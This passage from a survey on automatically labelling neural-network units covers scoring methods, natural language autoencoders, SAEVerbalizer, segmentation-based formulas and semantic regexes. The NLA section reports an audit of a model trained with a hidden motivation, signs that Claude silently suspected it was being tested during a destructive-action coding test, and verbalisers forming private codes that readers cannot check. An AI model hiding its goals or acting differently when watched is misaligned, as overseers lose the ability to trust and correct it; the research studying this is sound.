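Near misses can also improve the list of words. The researchers showed a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, a grid of nine activating images and asked for three concepts they all shared. The contrastive prompt added a grid of nine near misses and asked for concepts in the first grid but not the second. For 200 units, the 600 answers contained 529 different labels with the near misses and 390 without them. For one unit whose activating pictures showed women in various settings, the near misses were mostly pictures of men, and the new labels described women instead of the activity.

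The main experiment covered 200 units in each of four networks or sparse autoencoders, and the table shows averages over the four. The activation columns give the average activation on generated pictures of the label, as a share of the unit's maximum on the probing images. The correlation is the same kind as in the tests of LINE.

| Method | Activation, fixed vocabulary | Activation, with labels from the contrastive prompt | Correlation, with those labels |
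|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 40.9% | 45.0% | 0.257 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 42.5% | 0.251 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 40.1% | 0.283 |
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 39.6% | 0.248 |

Contrastive Semantic Projection extends SemanticLens, which averages the embeddings of the activating images. Linear Explanations fits a simple model to the neuron's whole range of activations, which explains why it does best on correlation. The new scoring improved on CLIP-Dissect by about 2.5 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. Adding labels from the vision-language model alone improved CLIP-Dissect by about four points, so better candidate labels helped more than better scoring. The correlations are much higher than in the tests of LINE, but the two sets of results aren't comparable because the researchers had selected the units with the highest average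 activation.

The subtraction worked as intended for the spiderweb unit. Other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden_spider", but this method labelled it "spider_web", and generated pictures of webs activated it much more strongly. But the subtraction can also remove the right answer. For a unit that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals from the same habitat, so subtracting them removed the animal content and left "elephant_tree", a plant, as the best match. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 restored "african_elephant", but there is no established rule for choosing $\gamma$ when the right answer is unknown.

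The choice of $\gamma$ mattered most in a medical test on 64 units from a model that detects skin cancer. Skin images look so alike that the activating images and their near misses had an average similarity of 0.96, so full subtraction ($\gamma = 1$) removed much of what the unit responds to. When GPT-5.2 proposed labels from both sets of images, the correlation was 0.216 for $\gamma = 1$, 0.229 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.253 for $\gamma = 0.5$. For one unit, most methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken, while Contrastive Semantic Projection chose "longitudinal nail streaks", which describes the patient. The researchers haven't yet asked dermatologists whether such labels are useful.

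## Labelling language-model features with other language models

Most of the vision experiments covered a few hundred units, so one person could have checked every label by eye, but a large language model has too many features for that. At one minute per feature, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 280 years to label the 34 million features of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website where people look up units and their labels, had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations, according to its November announcement.

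Text also has fewer annotations than photographs, since nobody has marked every legal clause or sarcastic remark in the billions of words used to train language models.

### Predicting activations from a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for this work. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model:

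1. Run 60,000 passages of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five passages with the highest activations, with a number beside each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 the description without the numbers, and have it predict the activation on each token of further passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

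In the third step GPT-4 simulates the neuron, so researchers call the result the *simulation score*. If $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the prediction, and a bar denotes the average, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here is an invented example with five tokens from a rental contract and two candidate labels.

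| Token | True activation | Prediction from "words of obligation in contracts" | Prediction from "legal language" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tenant | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| shall | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| pay | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| rent | 0 | 0 | 4 |

For the first label, the averages are 2 and 3. The products of the deviations add up to 50, and the squared deviations to 48 and 80, so the score is 50/√(48 × 80), or 0.81. The second label scores 20/√(48 × 24), or 0.59, which is rather high for a label that fits four of the five tokens about equally well. Contracts that don't activate the unit at all would reveal the second label's weakness, but a test made of the most activating passages and random text contains few such contracts.

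According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter account of the same project, over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. People still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

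Even the best scores overstated how accurate the labels were. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the top-scoring 0.6% of these neurons, treating each label as a prediction of when the neuron would be active. The precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted activations didn't occur.

OpenAI argued that the method would improve as language models did, and in its early results more capable models did write higher-scoring labels. Later evidence is less clear. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and that both scored about as well as a person's. The choice of unit to label made more difference, as SAE features scored significantly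 higher than neurons.

### Cheaper scores

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues show Llama a set of 40 short passages with the active tokens marked. They estimate that labelling a million features this way costs $200. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, had earlier estimated a cost of $1,300 for 1.5 million features, compared with about $200,000 using previous methods.

Checking the labels costs the most, because simulation requires a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is unnecessary. An SAE feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of passages, so a good label mainly has to distinguish active passages from inactive ones. They propose four cheaper scores based on this idea. The costs below are for 100,000 features with 100 passages each, using Llama 3.1 70B except for embedding. The last column gives the rank correlation with human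 ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | What the scoring model does | Cost | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | decides whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | decides whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | measures whether the label makes active passages easier to predict | no estimate | 0.34 |
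| Embedding | compares the embeddings of label and passage | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing performs best, though the comparison somewhat favours it. Raters gave the top mark to labels that described "the activation of the tokens", which is close to what fuzzing measures. Fuzzing can also miss a fault that detection catches. Suppose a feature is active on "shall" in contracts but not in the Bible. The label "the word 'shall'" identifies the right token in every contract, so it scores well on fuzzing, but on detection it wrongly predicts activity in the Bible verses.

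The labels also depend on which passages the labelling model is shown. Labels based on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific but missed many weaker activations. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activation strengths covered more of these but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

Like IoU, all these scores don't measure how a unit affects the model's later computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could be preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences, and the label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

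*Intervention scoring*, also from Paulo and colleagues, addresses this. They strengthen a feature while the model is writing and check whether the change in the text matches the label:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{text with intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

The probabilities come from a scoring model. If it gives the label "words about reputation" a probability of 0.001 after ordinary text and 0.008 after the altered text, the difference in log probability is log 8, or about 2.1. A very strong intervention can make a model repeat one word forever, which is easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

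The reputation label describes a real feature of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Strengthening the feature makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. Some features that look unintelligible from the passages that activate them may therefore have a clear effect on the output, which a label based only on those passages would not describe.

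### Labels that are too broad

Bills and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report the same problem for SAE features. They also report that a single phrase can't adequately describe a feature that is still polysemantic.

They make the test harder by searching for *close negatives*, the textual counterpart of the near misses in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. In the rental example, these would be contract sentences that don't activate the unit, and the label "legal language" would wrongly predict that they do.

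Ma and colleagues also divide the label into separate components, so that a feature with two meanings can have two descriptions. They revise labels repeatedly by searching a tree of alternatives, which lets them explore several revisions instead of committing to the first. Both changes improved the labels, and the close negatives revealed biases in earlier methods that random negatives had not. The components are still ordinary prose, whereas semantic regexes restrict the label to a formal pattern.

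### Describing a whole activation

The methods described so far give the labelling model only text and numbers for one unit at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model that takes the activations directly as input. This natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the complete list of activations at one token in a few short paragraphs. The description applies only to that token in that text, so it doesn't label units in the usual sense.

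An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The *verbaliser* receives the list of activations $h$ in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor* reads only $z$ and tries to recover $h$. Training minimises the squared error of this round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

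AR is the reconstructor and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average explains none of the variance, and a perfect reconstruction explains all of it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to good reconstructions.

This objective does not require $z$ to be readable or related to the meaning of $h$. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They later penalise the verbaliser for straying far from the style of these summaries. The first stage explains 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this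 to 60–80%. The descriptions thus start out as one model's guesses about how another thinks, which the researchers concede introduces unknown biases.

The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In these conversations, the verbaliser's descriptions included mentions of that language well before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

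Researchers can also edit a description and feed the change back into the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

In a more demanding test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to misbehave, and an AI auditor had to discover the model's hidden motivation without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

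Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that NLA descriptions can contain information missing from a model's answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, usually guessed a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. Some of that advantage could come from the verbaliser's own inferences, which can go beyond what the activations contain.

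### Invented details

The descriptions also include false statements. One of Bazzani and Mossing's passages announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, but the verbaliser placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions typically get the details wrong in this way while capturing the theme. They also found that statements are more likely to be true if they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction kept improving.

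Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a reason for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that the description is true. If the reconstructor returns the right activation for a text that names the wrong university, training doesn't penalize the error.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how common this is in a publicly available NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The test changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2% made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed real cases at the same rate, the share would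 still be only 7 or 8%. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, while masking the content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction evidently depends far more on the general subject than on the details. Separate measurements suggest that the activations contain little information about many of these details.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor as a judge to compare candidate descriptions of an activation. The true description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of the time against fluent descriptions that differed from it in one false claim. That result is compatible with guessing, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The judge also had the original activation, which a human reading the description would not have.

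More troublingly, the two models may develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. This happened in all five standard training runs in Dingeto's synthetic tests, where the true content of every activation was known. The released models seem less prone to this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions and translated them into French with little loss in reconstruction accuracy, and Denamganaï's rewriting test also found no sign of a code.

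Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the descriptions against the text and rewarded the verbaliser for true statements. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims but became vague. For the Cornell passage, for example, it wrote "likely university setting". Limiting the reward to a final 50 rounds, after 500 without it, improved accuracy substantially with only a small increase in vagueness. They also found that after the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less informative about historical periods and about methods for solving mathematical problems, while reconstruction continued to improve. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, since a text can become better at identifying an activation and less useful to a reader.

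Auditors most want statements about what the model believes, but these are much harder to verify than details about a text, which can be checked against the text itself. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions suggested in 16% of cases that it suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this. Such signs were rarer in ordinary use and tended to become less frequent when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that only registers artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The experiments don't rule this out. Testing artificial-looking prompts from real users would help distinguish between these explanations.

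### From activations back to features

A verbaliser can also label single units if it is given an SAE feature's direction (the $W_i$ in the formula for SAEs) in place of an ordinary activation. Neuronpedia tried this in May 2026 and got passable labels for some features. Its staff called the attempt "super unscientific" because they didn't know why it worked, but it was cheaper than asking a leading model to read passages.

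A small experiment later that year instead used an NLA to describe the activations behind a feature's five most activating passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned these descriptions into a label. The experiment compared this method with a variant of it and with the standard method, in which the model reads the passages themselves. For each of 40 random features of Gemma 3 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to distinguish the next ten most activating passages from ten that activated other features.

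All three methods scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. For each method, about 40% of the label embeddings were closer on average to the inactive passages than to the active ones. The author called the new method "terrible" and suspected that either the labels or the scores were "somewhat broken". The author suggests that one reason is that five top passages are a poor guide to weaker activations. For example, one standard label was about Redbubble, an online marketplace. The top three passages mentioned Redbubble, but others that activated the feature concerned a honey shop, a software fix and an Indian bandit. Another possible reason, for the NLA labels, is that activations deep in the network can move away from the words of the input.

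Forty features are too few to rank the methods, and the poor results may be due as much to the features as to the labels. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 200 random features from another layer of the same model. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label on Neuronpedia. If the layer in the small experiment was similar, about 31 of the 40 features had no clear pattern for a label to describe.

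Meng and colleagues' own method trains a language model specifically to label SAE features. They take a short prompt that ends with "The target concept is:" and add the feature's direction to the model's internal representation of the last few tokens:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar n\, \hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the average length of the representations at those tokens, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.2. They then train the layers after this point to complete the sentence with the feature's label from Neuronpedia. Because many of those labels are unreliable, another language model first removes features with incoherent passages or vague labels. After training, the model can label a new feature from its direction alone.

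On two sets of 1,000 new features, the best version's labels agreed with the existing ones 52% and 56% of the time, compared with less than 2% before training. A version built on a one-billion-parameter model stayed below 20%, and late layers were harder even for the largest model. Without further training, the best version reached 64% and 66% on comparable sets from a second SAE for the same layer.

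These figures are hard to interpret as accuracy. The judge counted two labels as agreeing even if one was much broader, so "animal" would match "pet". The test sets also contained only features that had passed the filter, so the results don't apply to the many features with no clear pattern.

Meng and colleagues argue that labels based on passages are superficial, yet they trained their model on such labels and tested it by measuring its agreement with them. Selected examples suggest that the model can sometimes improve on the labels it learned from. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labelled it "forever", the word on which the feature was consistently most active. When the researchers injected the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, the model produced "love of coffee". The model evidently responds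 to the content of the directions, but these selected cases can't show how often its labels are right.

These methods extend coverage considerably. Once trained, SAEVerbalizer can label a whole SAE without running any text through the network, and an NLA can describe activity for which no feature exists. But a reader can no longer trace a label to its evidence. Someone who doubts a label from Bills and colleagues can read the five passages GPT-4 was given, and someone who doubts an attention rule can recalculate it from the weights. The only evidence for SAEVerbalizer's label "forever" is a list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbaliser a black box because they can't determine which part of an activation led to a given statement.

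Researchers can test a label from SAEVerbalizer by collecting passages that activate the feature, but this requires the computation the method was meant to save. It also may not work for some features. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in one large SAE were never active. SAEVerbalizer could label these features as easily as any others, but researchers would have no passages to check the labels against.

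## Combining logical labels with neural models

A third group of methods combines symbolic and neural labelling. A neural model supplies the annotations or the wording, but the label must take a form with a defined meaning, such as a logical formula, a text pattern or a program. LINE doesn't belong to this group, because Zaigrajew and colleagues accept any phrase their language model writes.

### Masks from a segmentation model

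Bau and colleagues had already replaced hand-drawn masks with a segmentation model in 2020, but their model knew only the concepts in its training data. An *open-vocabulary* segmentation model accepts any list of words. It typically combines a network that finds regions in a picture with a model like CLIP, which matches the words to them. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use such a model to label neurons:

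1. A user writes down the concepts to look for, in one or more lists.
2. For each list, the segmentation model assigns every pixel of every probing image to one of the concepts.
3. A beam search finds the logical formula that overlaps most with the neuron's activity, as in Mu and Andreas' compositional explanations.

The separate lists let a pixel have labels at different levels of generality, such as "cat" and "animal", so the search can use whichever concept fits the neuron better. If both labels were on the same list, the model could assign only one of them to each pixel of a cat, and which one it assigned would depend on biases from its training.

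La Rosa and Gilpin also divide each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and look for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. Their guaranteed search, described earlier, could replace the beam search.

They tested whether labels get worse without human annotations by labelling 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, using images from ADE20K, which come with human-drawn masks. The open-vocabulary model received the names of ADE20K's concepts but not the masks. For comparison, they updated Bau and colleagues' approach with a newer segmentation model that has a fixed list of concepts. The table shows the average IoU.

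| Activation range | Human masks | Fixed-list model | Open-vocabulary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the quality of the explanations isn't noticeably worse. However, they score each formula on the masks that produced it, so the scores don't show which labels are right. For example, the segmentation model often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. If a neuron responded to such tanks, the label "arcade machine" could get a high IoU on the model's masks. Scoring both sets of formulas on the human masks would be fairer, and easy because the two methods share a vocabulary.

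### Labelling a bird classifier

The method is most useful where nobody has drawn suitable masks. La Rosa and Gilpin's example is a ResNet-50 that distinguishes bird species. They took most of their concepts from the bird dataset's category names, such as "black footed albatross", "blue bird's wing" and "curved bird's bill". They then revised the lists over several rounds and added ADE20K's concepts to cover backgrounds such as water.

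A method that needs human masks can't use these bird photographs, so the comparison uses ADE20K's images, run through the bird classifier. The table gives averages over 2,048 neurons for the strongest activations.

| Score | Human masks (ADE20K images) | Fixed-list model | Open-vocabulary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Share of the active area that the label covers | 0.144 | 0.674 | 0.188 |
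| Share of the label's area that is active | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.131 |

The fixed-list model's vocabulary included "bird" but no species or colours. Its labels therefore covered two thirds of the active area, but only 3% of the area they covered was active. They were too broad, like the label "animal" for the "pet" unit, but much more so. With the human masks, some neurons of the bird classifier received labels such as "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (0.22). Those neurons may respond to pool tables, but the labels don't help explain how the network tells birds apart.

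The open-vocabulary method's lead depends partly on the segmentation model. La Rosa and Gilpin tried five, with average IoUs between 0.042 and 0.077 in the strongest range, and one did worse than the human masks from the wrong dataset. They used CAT-Seg, which scored best, for their main results. They had refined the concept lists for CAT-Seg, which may explain some of its advantage, and they expect that adapting the lists to the other models would raise their scores too.

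### What raters thought of the formulas

La Rosa and Gilpin used an online platform to recruit 100 people with experience in evaluating AI, and excluded three who had finished suspiciously fast. The participants saw a neuron's formula next to images of its active regions. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), they rated how many of the formula's concepts were visible in those regions (*aligned*), had the right level of detail (*precise*) and were informative for the network's task (*relevant*).

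| Network | Source of masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Fixed-list model | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Open-vocabulary model | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human (ADE20K images) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Fixed-list model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open-vocabulary model | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene classifier, the ratings for human and open-vocabulary masks didn't differ significantly, which supports the claim that little is lost.

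The relevance rating of 4.30 on birds may reflect the concept lists more than the neurons. The researchers had compiled the lists from attributes that distinguish species, so a label like "curved bird's bill" would look relevant to the task regardless of what the neuron responded to. The fixed-list model did better on alignment, which depends more on the neuron, but that isn't a real success either, because "bird" is true of every photograph in the dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that raters were reluctant to give a very low score to a label that was only slightly too general.

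The sample of neurons was also small. Each network had 60 questions, each about a different neuron, divided among three methods and three ratings. If they were divided evenly, each average in the table is based on only six or seven neurons. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend keeping measures such as IoU as the main way to evaluate these formulas.

### Where the two sets of masks disagree

On ADE20K, the human and open-vocabulary versions used the same images, concepts and search, so any difference between their labels must come from the masks. The two versions shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of the labels, from the weakest activations to the strongest.

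The disagreements at weak activations hardly matter, because these activations often match no concept. The search then falls back on a default formula, which may contain "building" with one set of masks and "person" with the other. Disagreements at the strongest activations matter most, because most labelling methods try to explain those activations. The two versions disagreed on 44% of the labels there, although their average IoUs were similar.

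Many of the disagreements are about names. With the human masks, one neuron's label was "cdplayer", and with the model's masks it was "videoplayer". The neuron probably responds to the same kind of box in both cases, and a broader concept such as "media player" would have covered both labels. To find out how common such cases are, La Rosa and Gilpin looked for shared parent concepts in WordNet and counted how often the conflicting concepts appeared in the same images:

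| Relation between the conflicting concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| WordNet has a suitable common parent | 4% |
| They appear together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| They appear together in more than 50% of the images | 17% |
| They rarely or never appear together | 19% |

The shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% of labels that differed. The second row includes pairs like "mountain" and "hill", which annotators and models distinguish differently. WordNet resolved few of the conflicts, partly because it is incomplete. For example, it couldn't unify "cushion" and "pillow".

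The last two rows are harder to dismiss as differences in wording. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute them to gaps in the vocabulary. If a neuron responds to a visual pattern that has no name in the list, each version may label it with a different object that happens to show the pattern.

Users can fill some of these gaps. Neuron 1 of the scene classifier was labelled "trade name, brand name, brand, marque" (a single ADE20K concept), with an IoU of 0.093. Its active regions looked like shops and shop windows, but ADE20K has no such concept, so the human masks also produced an indirect label. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and had the model redraw the masks. The new formula included the added concepts and had a higher IoU.

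In this example, the user changes the vocabulary but not the label. If someone suggests an unsuitable concept, the model still looks for it in the images, but the search rejects it because it overlaps less with the neuron's activity. However, adding a concept can change the masks of other concepts on the same list, because the model assigns each pixel to only one of them. In La Rosa and Gilpin's experiments, this mostly affected the exceptions in a formula, such as "AND NOT car".

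Anyone can inspect the concept lists and masks and recalculate the IoU of every formula, but they can't see why the segmentation model labels a region a shop. The model has to give every pixel a label from the list, so it mislabels unlisted objects unless a catch-all concept such as "background" absorbs them. It also handles patterns badly, because its makers tuned it on phrases like "a photo of a ...", which suit objects better.

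*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* argues that labels from vision-language models are opaque because the models are. Its own labels avoid this problem because they use only measurements with exact mathematical definitions, but a list of texture measurements wouldn't have produced the label "shop". The objection to vision-language models is also weaker for masks than for finished labels, since a person can see that the model has mistaken a tank for an arcade machine without knowing why it did.

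### Patterns instead of sentences

The segmentation model leaves the choice of label to an explicit search. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, let a language model choose the label but require it to write in a small formal language. They designed the language by inspecting thousands of language-model features on Neuronpedia and adding new elements until they could describe every feature they had examined. It resembles regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, but it also covers meaning. Its three basic elements are:

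| Element | Example | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | exactly "color" |
| lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| field | `[:field color:]` | words in the category, such as "red" and "blue" |

Elements written one after another must appear in that order. A vertical bar between two elements means "or", and a question mark makes an element optional. A pattern can also be limited to a context, such as politics.

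One feature of GPT-2 is active on times in the afternoon and evening. Its description is

`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

This matches "7:30 p.m." but not "7:30 a.m." or "half past seven in the evening", because the exact characters "p.m." have to follow the time. A description with a context is

`@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])`

It matches "30 years" in "sentenced to 30 years in prison" but not "four years" in "spent four years living in California".

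To produce such a description, GPT-4o-mini receives a definition of the language, four worked examples, and the feature's ten most activating passages with the active words marked. Boggust and colleagues compared these descriptions with ordinary sentences produced by the methods of Bills and colleagues and of Paulo and colleagues. They used GPT-4o-mini to write and score all the labels. The scores below are averages for 100 features from each layer of GPT-2.

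| Score | What it measures | Bills | Paulo | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | whether texts written from the label activate the feature | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | whether the label identifies activating passages | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | whether the label identifies the active words | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Purity | how precisely the label separates activating from random passages | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
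| Faithfulness | whether the label fits what the model writes when the feature is strengthened | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Boggust and colleagues describe semantic regexes as "on par" with natural language, which is too generous. They compared six scores on each of three sets of features, and reported that the regexes were significantly within 5% of natural language in only five of the 18 cases. The regexes beat Bills and colleagues' method on several scores, but compared with Paulo and colleagues' sentences, they were about equal on clarity and worse on every other score in all three sets. Some of this gap may come from the scoring model, which sometimes misread the regex language it had just learned from its prompt. But the regexes still scored lower on detection, at 0.82 compared with 0.86, when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini.

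In return, the labels are shorter and more uniform. Their median length was 41 characters, against 139 for Paulo and colleagues' method and 55 for that of Bills and colleagues. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature repeatedly from different passages, it produced identical patterns 33.6% of the time, against 0% and 12.2% for sentences. Requiring identical wording favours a formal language, since two different sentences can mean the same thing. But uniform wording is also useful in practice, because a program can find duplicate features by comparing strings. For example, two features of Gemma 2 2B had the natural-language labels "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" but the same pattern, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

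The structure also lets researchers study thousands of labels at once. Boggust and colleagues counted the elements in each pattern and found that later layers needed more elements and more fields. They take this as evidence that features become more complex with depth, in line with earlier research. But GPT-4o-mini also writes long, incoherent patterns for features with many unrelated meanings, so part of the increase could reflect features that are harder to label.

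### Can people use the patterns?

Boggust and colleagues showed feature descriptions to 24 AI experts at Apple, where several of the researchers work. Each expert saw three features described by patterns and three others described by sentences from Paulo and colleagues' method. For each feature, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss.

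People did at least as well with patterns as with sentences on nine of the 12 features. Everyone who read the "p.m." pattern included "p.m." in their phrases, whereas one reader of the sentence took it to mean any time in the evening. Another feature was active on variants of "expected to". Its sentence added that the phrase indicates "anticipation or prediction", which misled a participant into offering a phrase with "expected to" as a near miss. The pattern, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, didn't include that description.

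The patterns could also be too short. One feature responded strongly to days of the week only when they appeared in full sentences, but `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write just "Monday". The longer description in ordinary language led people to write longer phrases, which activated the feature more.

Only about six people saw each description, and the researchers picked features for which both descriptions were accurate. The study therefore tests whether people can read an accurate pattern, and suggests they can after very little instruction. It can't show whether this advantage outweighs the lower accuracy of patterns across all features.

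A reader can see exactly which elements a pattern contains, but not how GPT-4o-mini got from the passages to the pattern. The pattern's meaning isn't always exact. A computer can check for the symbol "p.m.", but a person or a language model has to decide whether a word belongs to a field or a passage to a context. Boggust and colleagues give the example of `[:field musician:]`, which describes a feature that responds to names like Taylor Swift. Most readers would expect it to match "guitarist" too. Symbols can also be ambiguous, because the language doesn't specify whether "fruit" matches "Fruit".

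### Programs that can replace part of the network

A program removes much of this ambiguity because a computer can run it. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, use a language model to write Python programs that imitate attention heads. A head is larger than a unit, since it produces a table of attention weights. The language model receives examples of these weights and writes a program that predicts them from the text alone.

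To compare the real weights $A$ with the predicted ones $\hat A$, Hayes and colleagues adapt IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose a token gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous token and 0.2 to the first one, while the program predicts 1 for the previous token and 0 for the first. The smaller values for each token add up to 0.8 (0.8 + 0) and the larger ones to 1.2 (1 + 0.2), so the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67.

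The researchers scored every program on every head, and the best match was usually a program that the language model had written for a different head. This was true of 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, another small language model. Using the best match for each head raised the average IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. The language model was more useful for proposing programs than for matching them to heads, so the researchers made the final choice using an explicit score.

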